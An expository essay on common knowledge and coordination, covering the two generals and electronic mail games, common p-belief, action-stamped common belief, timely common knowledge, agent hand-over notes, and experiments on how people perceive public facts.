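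Either of two changes would solve the problem. If the message always took exactly one second, its contents would be common knowledge one second after A sent it. The same is true if A and B share a clock and the message includes the time of sending, because both then know that it must have arrived within one second of that time. In both cases A and B can change their state of knowledge at the same moment, which is essential because nobody can know that a fact is common knowledge before the others do.

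*Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) has an example with a shared timetable, in which two newspapers receive a leak on condition that they publish it simultaneously or not at all. In one version, both have the story by time 3, and by time 7 each knows that the other has it. They still have to wait until time 9, when the leak becomes common knowledge.

Real systems always leave some uncertainty about clocks and delays. Halpern and Moses prove that under such uncertainty, a fact that is not common knowledge at the start never becomes common knowledge. This applies to people as well. The muddy children do not all take in their father's words at the same instant, so strictly speaking his announcement never becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) observe in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that the same is true of anything new that people bring up in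 a video meeting, because the connection delays vary. Yet people and computers reach agreements all the time.

### How finely to divide time

Fagin and colleagues resolve this paradox by asking how finely a model should divide time. If it divides the muddy children's game into rounds, everyone hears the father in the same round, and his announcement becomes common knowledge. If it divides the same game into milliseconds, and each child takes 8 to 10 milliseconds to hear and process a remark, the announcement never becomes common knowledge.

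Fagin and colleagues choose between the two models by looking at what the children have to do. If each child must answer "yes" when it knows whether it is muddy and "no" otherwise, the rule of counting muddy foreheads works in both models, as long as no child hears another's answer before giving its own. The coarser model is therefore good enough for this task, but it would not be if the children had to answer at exactly the same instant.

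Halpern and Moses make the related point that agents can safely act as if something were common knowledge as long as none of them ever encounters evidence to the contrary. They warn that an agent can make a mistake by relying on the assumption in the brief interval before it comes true. For example, when a database has copies at several sites, the sites usually record a transaction at slightly different times, and their records may disagree until the last site has recorded it.

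Measuring time more coarsely does not help the generals, because their messenger may never arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses make a similar distinction. A few seconds into a video meeting, they write, the participants may as well treat the opening words as common knowledge, but in the electronic mail game the lack of common knowledge changes what the players should do.

### The electronic mail game

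The two generals insist on certainty, though most people act with less. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) considers players who weigh gains against losses. Two players must coordinate in one of two situations, and only one of them learns which it is. Their computers automatically exchange confirmations until a message is lost. In the version presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, each player can see on a screen how many messages her own system has sent.

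*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) retells the game with two generals, A and B. General A learns whether the enemy is prepared. If the enemy is unprepared, she sends B a message, B confirms it, A confirms the confirmation, and so on. Suppose the enemy is prepared with probability 0.2 and each message is lost with probability 0.1.

| What happens | Probability |
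|---|---|
| The enemy is prepared, and A sends nothing | 0.2 |
| A's first message goes astray | 0.08 |
| It arrives, but B's reply goes astray | 0.072 |
| The reply arrives, but A's second message goes astray | 0.0648 |
| The exchange goes on longer | 0.5832 |

A general who stays put gets 0. If both attack an unprepared enemy, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a prepared enemy, gets −2.

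Suppose B has heard nothing. The enemy is then prepared with probability 0.2/0.28 = 0.71. Even if A were certain to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, B's average payoff from attacking would be −1.14, so he does not attack.

Now suppose A knows that the enemy is unprepared but gets no reply. Either her message went astray, which had a probability of 0.1, or it arrived and the reply went astray, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability that B never got her message is therefore

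0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 1/(2 − 0.1) = 0.53.

In that case B stays put. So even if he is certain to attack when he does have a message, attacking earns A an average of 9/19 − 2 × 10/19 = −0.58, and she stays put as well.

Suppose B has received one message but no answer to his reply. With probability 0.53 his reply was lost, in which case A has no reply and, as shown above, does not attack. B's average payoff from attacking is therefore again −0.58 at best, so he does not attack either. The same calculation applies to A if she has one reply but not a second, and to every later step. When the enemy is unprepared, ten or more messages arrive about 35% of the time. The generals then have mutual knowledge of depth ten or more that the enemy is unprepared, but they still never attack. A more reliable messenger would not help, because the probability that a general's own last message was lost is 1/(2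 − ε), which is greater than one half for every loss rate ε above zero.

*Faulty Communication*, a later article on variations of the game, finds that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and for larger groups that meet in public but never all at once.

The generals would do better if they followed orders. Suppose their commander counts a failed attack as −2 for the whole army and orders A to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and B to attack whenever he has a message. The average result is 0.72 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.56. If A has to wait for a reply, it falls to 0.50. According to Morris and Shin, the generals in the game cannot follow such orders because they cannot bind themselves in advance and each would rather the other be the one to attack alone.

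Uncertain delays can also prevent a coordinated attack. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, A's only message is certain to arrive, but it is equally likely to take no time or one second, and the generals have no shared clock. They gain at a steady rate while both are attacking, and a general who attacks alone loses at a faster rate. Suppose A plans to attack x seconds after sending the message and B plans to attack y seconds after receiving it. A will not start until she is sure that B has, so x = y + 1. B has to allow for the message having taken no time, so to be sure that A has started, he needs y = x. No plan satisfies both equations, so nobody attacks in the only equilibrium. If we ignored the one-second uncertainty, we would wrongly conclude that they could attack together.

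### Common p-belief

Depth of mutual knowledge is a poor measure of how close a group is to common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a better one, common p-belief. For a fact to be common p-belief, each member of the group must give it a probability of p or more, must be equally confident that all the members do this, and so on without end.

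The payoffs determine how high p has to be. If a general assigns probability q to the enemy being unprepared and the other general attacking, then attacking earns q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2 on average, which is positive when q is above 2/3. If the loss is M instead of 2, the threshold is M/(M + 1). When p is above the threshold and it is common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared, there is an equilibrium in which both generals attack.

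They can reach this level with a single message. Suppose A sends one message when the enemy is unprepared, and B never replies. If the message arrives, B is certain that the enemy is unprepared, and A gives a probability of 0.9 that the message arrived. Both generals therefore give its arrival a probability of at least 0.9 whenever it arrives, so it is then common 0.9-belief that the enemy is unprepared. A can attack after sending the message and B after receiving it. Attacking gives A 0.7 on average, and the generals attack together 90% of the time when the enemy is unprepared.

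Exchanging confirmations with no set limit does not produce even common ½-belief, because a missing reply is evidence that something went wrong. If A expects no reply, she is 90% sure that B has her message. If B is supposed to reply and she hears nothing, her confidence drops to 47%, even though the messenger is just as reliable. The exchange always ends with a missing message, so each general is always left less than half sure that their last message arrived.

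Acknowledgements are harmless if everyone knows which one is last. Suppose B replies once and A never confirms. B can then attack if he receives the message, and A can attack if the reply arrives. B is 90% sure that his reply arrived, which is enough for him to attack.

A broadcast to several agents works the same way, except that the sender needs all of them to receive it. If each copy fails independently with probability 0.1, she can be 73% sure that all of three recipients got the message, but only 66% sure with four, which is just under the threshold. If the copies only fail together, she can be 90% sure that everyone got it, however many recipients there are.

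The generals' difficulties also shrink if they share the loss from a failed attack, so that both get −2 when either attacks alone. A general who stays put now risks that loss if the other attacks, so the threshold falls to M/(2M + 1), or 0.4. A's 47% is then enough for her to attack without a reply, even in the endless exchange. Morris and Shin report that when the threshold p is below one half and all agents start from the same probabilities, a fact that is likely enough to begin with will probably be common p-belief, however badly the agents communicate. For example, if the enemy is unprepared with probability 0.99, this is common 0.4-belief with probability at least 0.97.

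Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows that replacing "knows" with "believes with probability p" in different standard definitions of common knowledge yields very different notions. One reason is that someone can be 90% sure of each of two things but less than 90% sure of both together.

Even very high common p-belief is not always enough. In peacetime, Morris and Shin's generals meet every weekend on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet, but above all they want to be close together. One of them sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong 10% of the time. Each does best to stand at the average of the places where the other might be, weighted by probability. The distance between one general's dry-weather and wet-weather spots is therefore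 0.8 times the distance between the other's. Since this holds in both directions, each distance is 0.64 times itself, so both must be zero. The generals can only pick one spot and ignore the weather. The same happens with any error rate above zero, because they can adjust their positions a little, whereas in the attack each has only two options.

### Lederman's two challenges

In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2018), Lederman argues instead that in both the coordinated attack and the e-mail game, it can be rational to attack after enough messages. The models exclude this because they assume that the generals have common knowledge of each other's rationality, an assumption he proposes to drop.

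Suppose, for example, that A believes B attacks as soon as he has any message. She then attacks once she has a reply, because it proves that her message arrived. B is actually as careful as she is, but he knows what she believes about him. He attacks once he has her second message, because she could only have sent it after getting his reply. If A knows this too, she waits for his second reply. Each extra level of knowledge about the other's reasoning delays the attack by one message, but if the number of levels is finite, the generals attack once enough messages arrive. A finite number is plausible for people, who seldom know how far others will follow such an argument. Two copies of the same program that know they are copies may be closer to the assumption that Lederman rejects.

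His other challenge is an example without messages or delays from his paper *Uncommon knowledge* (2018), which Bozdag and Roy (2025) quote in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*. Roman and Columba, both ideal reasoners, are on a game show, in full view of each other and the stage. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with another boat. If the new mast is taller and both press their buttons, each wins $1,000. If it is not taller, or only one of them presses, whoever pressed pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, and anyone would say it is out in the open that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

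But nobody can judge a height exactly by eye. Suppose each player must allow that the mast looks up to 5 cm shorter to the other, and both know this. If it looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 295 cm to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 290 cm to Roman. After 40 steps, the chain reaches a mast that looks 100 cm tall and may be no taller than the first one. So it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Nearly everything people learn by looking is inexact in this way, and Lederman concludes that for practical purposes there is no common knowledge.

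Bozdag and Roy accept that common knowledge in this sense fails, but they deny that a fact must be common knowledge in this sense to be out in the open. They return to Lewis's account, which is based on reasons to believe and starts from a shared situation. Here, the two players are in plain view of each other and the boat. This gives each player reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm and that the other is in the same situation. The players also share standards of reasoning, so each has reason to expect the other to draw the same conclusions, and they therefore have reasons to believe at every level.

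Lederman's chain does not undermine these reasons, because someone can have a good reason to believe something without being able to rule out the opposite. In Bozdag and Roy's formal model, the mast is 300 cm in the world that is most plausible for each player, and worlds with slightly shorter or taller masts are possible but less plausible. The chain can run through any possible world, so it eventually leads below 100 cm. A reason to believe depends only on the most plausible worlds, where the mast is always 300 cm.

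This account convincingly explains why the mast seems public, but whether to press the button depends on how strong the reasons are and on what is at stake. With the prizes as given, Roman should press if he thinks the probability that Columba will press is above 1/11, so he can press despite considerable doubt. If the prize were $100 and the penalty $1,000, he would need to be more than 91% sure. Suppose that both players then press only if the mast looks taller than some cutoff. A player who sees a mast right at the cutoff thinks it is about equally likely to look taller or shorter to the other, so the chance that the other will press is only about 50%, which is too low. The players would have to raise the cutoff, but the same problem would arise at the new one. Morris and Shin note that small errors of observation can have the same consequences as the endless exchange of messages.

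### Retries and timeouts

Software agents usually deal with an unreliable network by resending a message if no reply arrives within a set time. In the earlier example, two agents want to move to a reserve database together. Here they have the same payoffs as the generals. Agent 1 sends up to three copies of a message proposing a time for the move, stopping when it gets a reply. Agent 2 replies to every copy it receives. Agent 2 moves if it receives a copy in time, and agent 1 moves if it receives a reply in time.

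If messages and replies each fail independently with probability 0.1, an attempt fails with probability 0.19. All three attempts fail with probability 0.007, so both agents move 99.3% of the time. Neither moves in the 0.1% of cases where no copy arrives, and agent 2 moves alone in the remaining 0.6%. Agent 2 is least confident that agent 1 will move when it has just answered the third copy, but it is still 90% sure.

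Agent 1 might also consider moving without a reply. If failures are independent, there is still an 85% chance after three timeouts that at least one copy arrived. But failures often have a common cause. If there was initially a 5% chance that agent 2's machine was down all along, three timeouts raise that chance to 88%. Requiring a reply is therefore safer, unless the designers know that failures are independent.

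More confirmations cannot eliminate the 0.6% risk. If agent 2 also had to wait for a confirmation of its reply, agent 1 would risk moving alone instead. The designers can decide which agent takes this risk and fix in advance which message is the last that matters. They can also make a lone move easy to undo. If an agent lost 0.1 instead of 2 by moving alone, it would need to be only 9% sure that its partner would move too. All these figures assume that the messages are genuine.

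Agent 1 could also keep resending the proposal until it gets a reply. If the network always recovers eventually, a copy is certain to arrive, but nobody can say by when. The agents still cannot gain common knowledge of the proposal or guarantee that they will act at the same moment. But many joint tasks only require that if one agent acts, the other eventually will, and Fagin and colleagues point out that guaranteed delivery is enough to ensure this.

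## Joint tasks whose parts are done at different times

The two generals needed common knowledge because they had to attack at the same moment. Much shared work is less demanding because one agent prepares something and another finishes it later. Influential theories of teamwork still treated common belief as a requirement for joint activity in general. They dealt with groups such as drivers in a caravan or a company of military helicopters, in which one member's deviation can leave the others stranded. Each member therefore acts only if she believes that the others will do their parts, and the theorists concluded that this has to be common belief. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) shows that this conclusion does not follow if the members act at different times.

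### General Y's traps

General Y is on a hill above an enemy camp, and her forces are too weak to win alone. She has to move on, but she knows General Z will pass the hill at noon the next day. Z has not heard about the enemy. Following her training, Y sets traps that will slow an enemy retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, Y receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks. The enemy tries to retreat, runs into the traps and loses.

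| Moment | Does Y believe that both do their parts? | Does Z believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, Y sets the traps | Yes | No, he does not know about the enemy |
| Day 2, 11:30, the false report arrives | No | No |
| Day 2, noon, Z attacks | No | Yes |

Common belief requires both generals to have the belief at the same moment, and they never do. Yet they clearly defeated the enemy together. Y's mistake at 11:30 does no harm because she has already set the traps. If the report had come earlier, she would not have set them.

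### Belief at the moment of action

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore consider each agent's beliefs only at the time that matters for that agent. Let a run be one complete way that events might unfold, and let t(i, r) be agent i's time in run r. Here Y's time is when she sets the traps, and Z's is when he arrives. For any statement p:

Eᵗp holds in run r exactly when every agent i in the group believes p at time t(i, r).

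Cᵗp holds in run r exactly when Eᵗp, EᵗEᵗp, EᵗEᵗEᵗp and so on all hold.

Cᵗp is time-stamped common belief. When Y sets the traps, she believes that Z will believe, when he arrives, that she set them. When Z arrives, he believes that she believed this, and so on, provided that each can count on the other to follow the training. The times can differ from run to run, so the definition works even if nobody knows exactly when Z will arrive.

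In a second version of the story, Y sets traps to the south of the enemy and then more traps to the west. She now acts at two different moments, and she needs the belief at both. Friedenberg and Halpern handle this by marking the moments at which each agent is acting towards the group's plan:

Eᵃp holds in run r exactly when every agent i in the group believes p at every moment in r when i is acting.

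Cᵃp holds in run r exactly when Eᵃp, EᵃEᵃp, EᵃEᵃEᵃp and so on all hold.

This is action-stamped common belief, which includes the time-stamped version as a special case. An agent that never acts does not need to believe anything. The agents also don't need to plan in advance. Y could have invented the traps on the spot, as long as her messenger was sure to reach Z.

### In what sense it is necessary and sufficient

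Jasper and Horace independently decide to rob the same bank on the same day. Each knows about only half of the security systems and disables that half. By luck, they disable all of the systems between them, and both escape with a fortune. Friedenberg and Halpern don't count this as joint behaviour, because neither man expected any help.

They turn this intuition into a condition. Let χ be the statement that every member of the group acts whenever the plan requires it. Behaviour is joint only if

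whenever agent i is acting, agent i believes χ,

for every member i, at every moment and in every run of the model. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that this condition holds exactly when χ is action-stamped common belief in every run.

One direction is immediate, because Cᵃχ includes Eᵃχ, which is the condition itself. For the other direction, suppose the condition holds, so Eᵃχ is true in every run. Agents believe whatever is true throughout the model, so they believe Eᵃχ whenever they act. EᵃEᵃχ is therefore true in every run, and repeating this step gives all the other levels.

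So the infinitely many levels follow from a strong assumption that nobody acts without believing χ in any run of the model. Suppose Z thinks that Y may have set the traps out of habit, without expecting anyone to come. The model must then include a run in which she does so, the condition fails in that run, and Z no longer believes that Y believed χ. But the traps are still in place, and Z can still attack and win. Conversely, if the enemy had captured Z on his way to the hill, Y would have acted with all the right beliefs and the plan would have failed. The theorem is about what makes behaviour joint, not whether it succeeds. Friedenberg and Halpern also accept that in looser kinds of cooperation the members need not be sure of one another. Even in the strict kind, an agent may be wrong about why the others are acting.

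In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) argues from what the task requires. If an agent may act only when a certain fact is true, it must know that fact when it acts. Otherwise the fact would be false in some situation that looks the same to the agent, and the agent would wrongly act there too. For example, a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money must turn away even a customer who has enough if it cannot reach the bank to check.

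Suppose that agents must act in a fixed order, and that agent 1 may act only if p is true. Agent 2 must know that agent 1 has acted, and therefore that agent 1 knew p, so K₂K₁p must hold. Agent 3 needs K₃K₂K₁p, and the tenth agent needs ten levels of nested knowledge. None of them needs common knowledge, and agent 1 needs no beliefs about the later agents. These conditions are enough if agent 1's work is useful or harmless by itself. But Y's traps are wasted effort if nobody attacks, so she also has to believe that Z will come.

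### Changing groups and abandoned tasks

Firefighters start work before they know who else is coming, and some leave before the fire is out. Friedenberg and Halpern allow for this by letting the group's membership vary over time and between runs. Eᵃp then requires that everyone who is a member at the moment of acting believes p. The first crew only has to believe that whoever comes later will do what is needed, and what a firefighter believes after going home doesn't matter.

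They warn that a system that requires full common belief may abandon a task it could complete. In their example, an earthquake has trapped people in a collapsed building that is safe to enter but not to leave. A heavy machine could lift the roof in a week. Alternatively, rescuers could go in and secure parts of the roof so that a robot can remove it piece by piece. Securing the roof makes it even more dangerous to leave until the robot has finished. The rescuers go in, expecting the robot in two or three hours, but it takes almost eight.

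When the robot arrives, the incident commander enters the plan and the fact that the rescuers have secured the roof. For all the robot knows, the rescuers have since abandoned the plan, so there is no common belief in it. If the robot's software requires common belief, the robot will not start, and everyone inside must wait a week. If the software requires only action-stamped common belief, the robot can start at once, because the rescuers believed in the plan when they secured the roof.

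This invented example works only because the rescuers have nothing left to do. If they had to move out of the way as the robot lifted each piece, they would be acting again, and the robot would need to know that they were still following the plan. Friedenberg and Halpern add that tests of cooperative ability could go wrong in a similar way. A test designed on the assumption that cooperation requires common belief might give a low score to an agent that cooperates well without it.

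### Weaker variants of common knowledge

Halpern and Moses had already defined several weaker variants of common knowledge for tasks with looser timing. They defined each variant by an equation like the one for Cp, with a change to when the agents must know.

| Variant | When each agent must know | Coordination it supports | What is enough to create it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a time bound | At some point in one short interval | All act within that interval | A broadcast that reaches everyone within the interval |
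| Eventual | At some time in the run | If one acts, all do at some time | Guaranteed delivery, however slow |
| Timestamped | At time T on its own clock | All act when their own clocks show T | Known limits on delays and clock differences |

If message delays have no limit, messages cannot create common knowledge within a time bound. If messages may get lost, neither common knowledge within a time bound nor eventual common knowledge can arise unless it would also arise when no messages get through. The fact that communication has failed meets this condition. Suppose two processors with synchronised clocks send each other "OK" every second, and each stops as soon as an expected "OK" is missing. When a message gets lost, its intended recipient notices and stops sending, and the sender notices the silence within another second. So they have common knowledge, within a bound of one second, that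 a message has failed.

Eventual common knowledge requires more than eventually reaching every finite level of mutual knowledge. If the two generals keep sending confirmations forever and every one arrives, they eventually reach each level. But neither general ever knows that the remaining confirmations will arrive, so they never have eventual common knowledge.

These variants treat all agents alike, but many tasks set different time limits for different agents. *Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) describes a car wash with three robots. Robot L washes the left side of a car in 4 minutes, and R washes the right side in 6. The drying robot, D, must wait until both have finished, but it must start within 5 minutes of the first one finishing, or the water will leave stains. So when L starts, it must know that R will start at most 3 minutes later and D at most 9 minutes later.

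Timely common knowledge therefore consists of a separate condition for each robot. L's condition is

L knows that the car is here, that R's condition holds at most 3 minutes from now, and that D's condition holds at most 9 minutes from now.

The conditions for R and D have the same form. Timely common knowledge is the weakest set of conditions that satisfies all three definitions together. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that it is necessary and sufficient for tasks in which one event triggers a response from each agent, with a time limit for each pair of agents. If every robot acts as soon as its own condition holds, no other rule based on the same communication is faster.

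The robots may be able to do this even if the car's arrival never becomes common knowledge. Suppose each robot notices the car on its own within 2 minutes. R can then start immediately, while L waits 1 minute and D waits 8. In the worst case, L finishes at minute 5 and D starts at minute 10, which is just in time. R finishes by minute 8, and D never starts before then.

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses apply a similar idea to a note sent by carrier pigeon, which takes between 7 and 8 hours to arrive. If pigeons always arrive, the note's contents are common knowledge between the sender when she releases the bird and the recipient when he receives it. This requires that in every possible run, either both events happen or neither does.

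Action-stamped common belief is easier to attain. Suppose that in the electronic mail game, A acts when she sees that the enemy is unprepared, and B acts when he has received a message. Each believes, when acting, that the enemy is unprepared, so this is action-stamped common belief. But A's message may never arrive, so it is not common knowledge in Gonczarowski and Moses's sense, and A still cannot be sure that B will attack.

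### A file and a hand-over note

Suppose agent 1 copies old database records into an archive file at 10:00, writes a note listing them, and shuts down. At 11:00 a scheduler starts agent 2, which reads the note and deletes those records from the database. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for coding agents, in which a newly started agent reads a hand-over file, along with lists of decisions and tasks, instead of the complete log.

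| Time | What agent 1 must believe | What agent 2 must believe |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00, agent 1 writes the file and the note | The file is complete, and agent 2 will read the note and delete the records | Nothing, as it is not running |
| Between 10:00 and 11:00 | Nothing, as it has shut down | Nothing |
| 11:00, agent 2 is about to delete | Nothing | Agent 1 finished the file, and the file still contains the listed records |

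The agents never run at the same time, but they can have action-stamped common belief that both do their parts. It also helps if agent 2 believes that agent 1 wrote the note for an agent that would delete the records. If the note mentions no damaged records, agent 2 can then infer that agent 1 found none. As in the muddy children puzzle, an agent can learn from another's silence only if the other would otherwise have spoken up.

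Moses's result about ordered actions assumes that p stays true once it is true. A file can change within an hour, so agent 2 should check the file against the note before deleting anything. If the archive is usable for only two hours, the agents also have a time limit, as in the car wash. Agent 1 must then believe that agent 2 will start in time, and the note must include the time it was written so that agent 2 can check whether there is still time.

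Suppose the note gets lost. If agent 2 deletes records only when it has a note, it deletes nothing. Agent 1 has then acted on a false belief, and its work is wasted. Because the note could be lost, its contents are not common knowledge in Gonczarowski and Moses's sense, even on days when it arrives.

Agent 1 can still act if agent 2 is likely enough to do its part. As with the generals, how likely that must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. A wasted archive does little harm, so even a small chance may be enough. Agent 1 must be much surer if it also has to lock the database until agent 2 has finished. Agent 2 does not risk acting alone, because a genuine note shows that agent 1 has already acted.

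A receipt from agent 2 would come too late to affect what agent 1 does. But a monitoring program could watch for it and start another agent if it hasn't arrived by noon. If agent 2 had deleted the records and only its receipt was lost, the new agent would have nothing to do.

An unread note is more dangerous if agent 2 deletes the old records anyway. On most days this does no harm because the file is complete, but that is luck, as it was for Jasper and Horace. If agent 1 crashes halfway through the archive, agent 2 will delete records that have no copy. Even a note that agent 2 reads may omit something important. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, and Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, study this problem in language models.

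## People and language models who share a fact: does it matter that they know it is shared?

We can prove what the generals and the muddy children need to know because they are ideal reasoners. We need experiments to find out whether people and language models, who are not ideal reasoners, behave differently when a fact is public. The most informative experiments give everyone the same fact and vary only what they learn about one another's knowledge.

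### A loudspeaker in the market

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, paired people in an online game as a butcher and a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit. Hot dog buns earned more only if hot dogs sold for a good price that day and the butcher made them. The butcher had a similar choice. Let p be the fact that working together pays today, and let the baker be agent 1.

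| Condition | How the news travels | What the baker knows | Share choosing to work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A messenger tells the baker, who learns nothing about what the butcher knows | K₁p | about 15% |
| Shared, first version | The messenger has also told the butcher, who does not know that the baker knows | K₁K₂p | about 50% |
| Shared, second version | The butcher also knows that the baker knows, but not that the baker knows about the butcher | K₁K₂K₁p | about 50% |
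| Common | A loudspeaker tells the whole market | Cp | about 85% |

Thomas gives these percentages in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, which reports a 2016 talk by co-author Steven Pinker, gives about 10%, just under half and about 90%. In both accounts, the loudspeaker made a large difference, although the baker knew the same thing about hot dogs in all four conditions.

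About half of the bakers make buns in both versions of the shared-knowledge condition, which is strange because their chances of success should be very different. In the first version, the butcher knows the price but has no idea what the baker knows, which puts the butcher in the same position as the baker in the private condition. If butchers behave like bakers, only about 15% of them will make hot dogs. In the second version, the butcher is in the position of the baker in the first version, so about half of the butchers should make hot dogs, which more than triples the baker's chances.

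So the bakers don't seem to work out how likely the butcher is to join in. Thomas also reports that only about 15% cooperated in the private condition, even when the researchers varied the payoffs or the number of people involved. Morris and Shin's generals would have compared the odds with a threshold set by the payoffs. The results fit better with the researchers' hypothesis that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category and take it as permission to coordinate.

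The same group found this sensitivity in other settings, which they review in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019). In one experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, participants had to sing to judges whom they could see on a video feed. All of the singers knew that the judges were watching them, but those who believed the judges knew the singers could see them were much more embarrassed than those who believed the judges did not know this.

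### What people infer from a public event

Animals and people can respond to a public signal without thinking about what anyone knows. Corals release their eggs and sperm together by the light of the full moon, and a loudspeaker might prompt people to cooperate just as directly. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) raise this objection to the earlier work, so they asked people what they thought others knew instead of what they themselves would do.

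In the first of two studies, 60 participants read stories about Edward and Sally. In one version of a story, the two are talking in their garden when a car crashes right in front of them. In another, Edward is alone in the garden, and Sally's roommate phones her to say that Edward saw a car crash. In a third, the roommate then tells Edward about the call. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how certain they were that Edward was having various thoughts. The simplest was that a car had crashed. Another was that Sally knew he was aware of the crash, which counts as two levels because it concerns her knowledge of his knowledge. Other thoughts had four or six levels.

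When the crash was public, the average ratings were 87.7 for the crash itself, 76.2 for two levels, 74.1 for four and 72.5 for six. After the first drop, extra levels made little difference. Participants were much less confident about the deeper thoughts in the versions that did not support them. Pinker and James Lee had found a similar contrast in an earlier study, in which people read about a man who propositions a colleague. Readers became less certain with each added level of who knew what when he hinted, but stayed certain throughout when he asked outright.

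De Freitas and colleagues then presented a statement with 18 nested levels of thought, too many for anyone to be expected to follow. Participants said which of three commentators they agreed with. One thought that such a statement would be true however long it got, one thought it would be false, and one thought there was no way to tell. When the crash was public, 63.3% sided with the first commentator. When only Sally knew that both of them knew, 23.3% did.

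The second study used cartoons, in case the difficulty came from the sentences. Its 57 participants watched two security guards notice spilled coffee in a library, with arrows showing who could see what. When the guards stood in the open and saw each other looking, 89.5% of participants accepted the 18-level thought, compared with 17.5% when the guards saw the spill from different aisles and did not see each other.

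De Freitas and colleagues propose that people can follow a few levels of who knows what, and also have a sense that some things are simply "out there". In public situations, people rely mainly on this sense, which amounts to a thought that refers to itself: we both know about the crash, and we both know all of this. This is the equation Cp = E(p and Cp) in everyday words, so people can derive further levels from it when they need them.

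An event has to be visibly public to have this effect. An act of vandalism that neighbours each watch through gaps in their curtains does not qualify. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) sets out what else is needed, following the psychologist Herbert Clark. Suppose Alice and Bob are sitting together as a dark cloud approaches. Rain is common ground between them if both have noticed the cloud, if its presence indicates to both that both have noticed it, and if it indicates to both that rain is coming. Anyone can check these three conditions, which go back to David Lewis's account. Bozdag and Roy used that account to explain why the sailboat's mast seems public. The question about 18 levels suits Lewis's account well, because it is about whether Edward has reason to believe something, whether or not he could think it through.

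People also lose track of levels and extend a few levels too far. In the library, participants gave ratings of about 30 to 36 to thoughts about the other guard's knowledge even when neither guard had seen the other. De Freitas and colleagues admit in a footnote that two of the three researchers, De Freitas and Pinker, made the same mistake when designing the questions. They assumed that one-sided information supports two levels until Huang noticed that it does not, which is why the questions jump from zero levels to two.

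The evidence that people extend levels too far is weaker than the evidence that they respond to publicity. Someone choosing a commentator at random would pick the first one a third of the time, so much of the 17.5% and 23.3% could be guessing. Participants may have given middling ratings partly because they were reluctant to use the ends of a scale, though De Freitas and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation. The participants were also judging characters in a story and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

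### The Canteen Dilemma

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tested how people act when they have a few levels of mutual knowledge and a mistake is expensive. The 802 participants played a game with much the same structure as the electronic mail game, but without messages.

Two colleagues come to work by bus between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart. Each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they want to meet in the canteen for coffee. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. They cannot talk to each other, and the worst outcome is for one to go to the canteen and the other to her office.

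Anyone who arrives at 9:00 has to go to their office. If you arrive at 8:50, your colleague either arrived at 8:40 or will arrive at 9:00, and in the second case she will go to her office. Since missing each other is so bad, you should go to yours too. If you arrive at 8:40, you are both certain to be in time. But your colleague may arrive at 8:50, and by the same argument she would then go to her office, so you should go to yours. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival time, back to 8:10.

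A proof that does not depend on how anyone weighs the risks also shows that the players can be sure of never missing each other only if they go to the office every time. Suppose their rule is that one of them goes to the canteen after arriving at 8:30. The other must then go there after arriving at 8:40, or they would miss each other whenever they arrive at those two times. By the same reasoning, the first must go there after arriving at 8:50, and the second after arriving at 9:00, which is forbidden.

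In terms of knowledge, let p be the fact that both arrive before 9:00.

| You arrive at | Your colleague arrives at | The most you know |
|---|---|---|
| 8:50 | 8:40 or 9:00 | You are in time yourself |
| 8:40 | 8:30 or 8:50 | p |
| 8:30 | 8:20 or 8:40 | p is mutual knowledge |
| 8:20 | 8:10 or 8:30 | p is mutual knowledge of depth 2 |
| 8:10 | 8:20 | p is mutual knowledge of depth 3 |

Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one level, just as another delivered message does for the generals. But p would never be common knowledge, no matter how early the earliest bus was.

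Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 participants online, who started with a $10 bonus and played up to ten rounds. In each round, they chose a destination and said how certain they were that their colleague had chosen the same one. They then lost an amount that depended on both answers.

| Stated certainty | Both in the canteen | Both in their offices | They miss each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.69 | $1.39 | $1.39 |
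| 75% | $0.29 | $0.58 | $2.77 |
| 99% | $0.01 | $0.02 | $9.21 |

Two players who always go to their offices and say they are 99% certain keep $9.80 after ten rounds. Bolander and colleagues prove that, whatever the exact penalties, the only other joint strategy that could be best is to go to the canteen whenever one arrives before 9:00. With these penalties, that strategy costs the players an average of $0.41 per round instead of $0.02, even if both state only 50% certainty at 8:50 and 9:00, when they cannot tell what the other will do.

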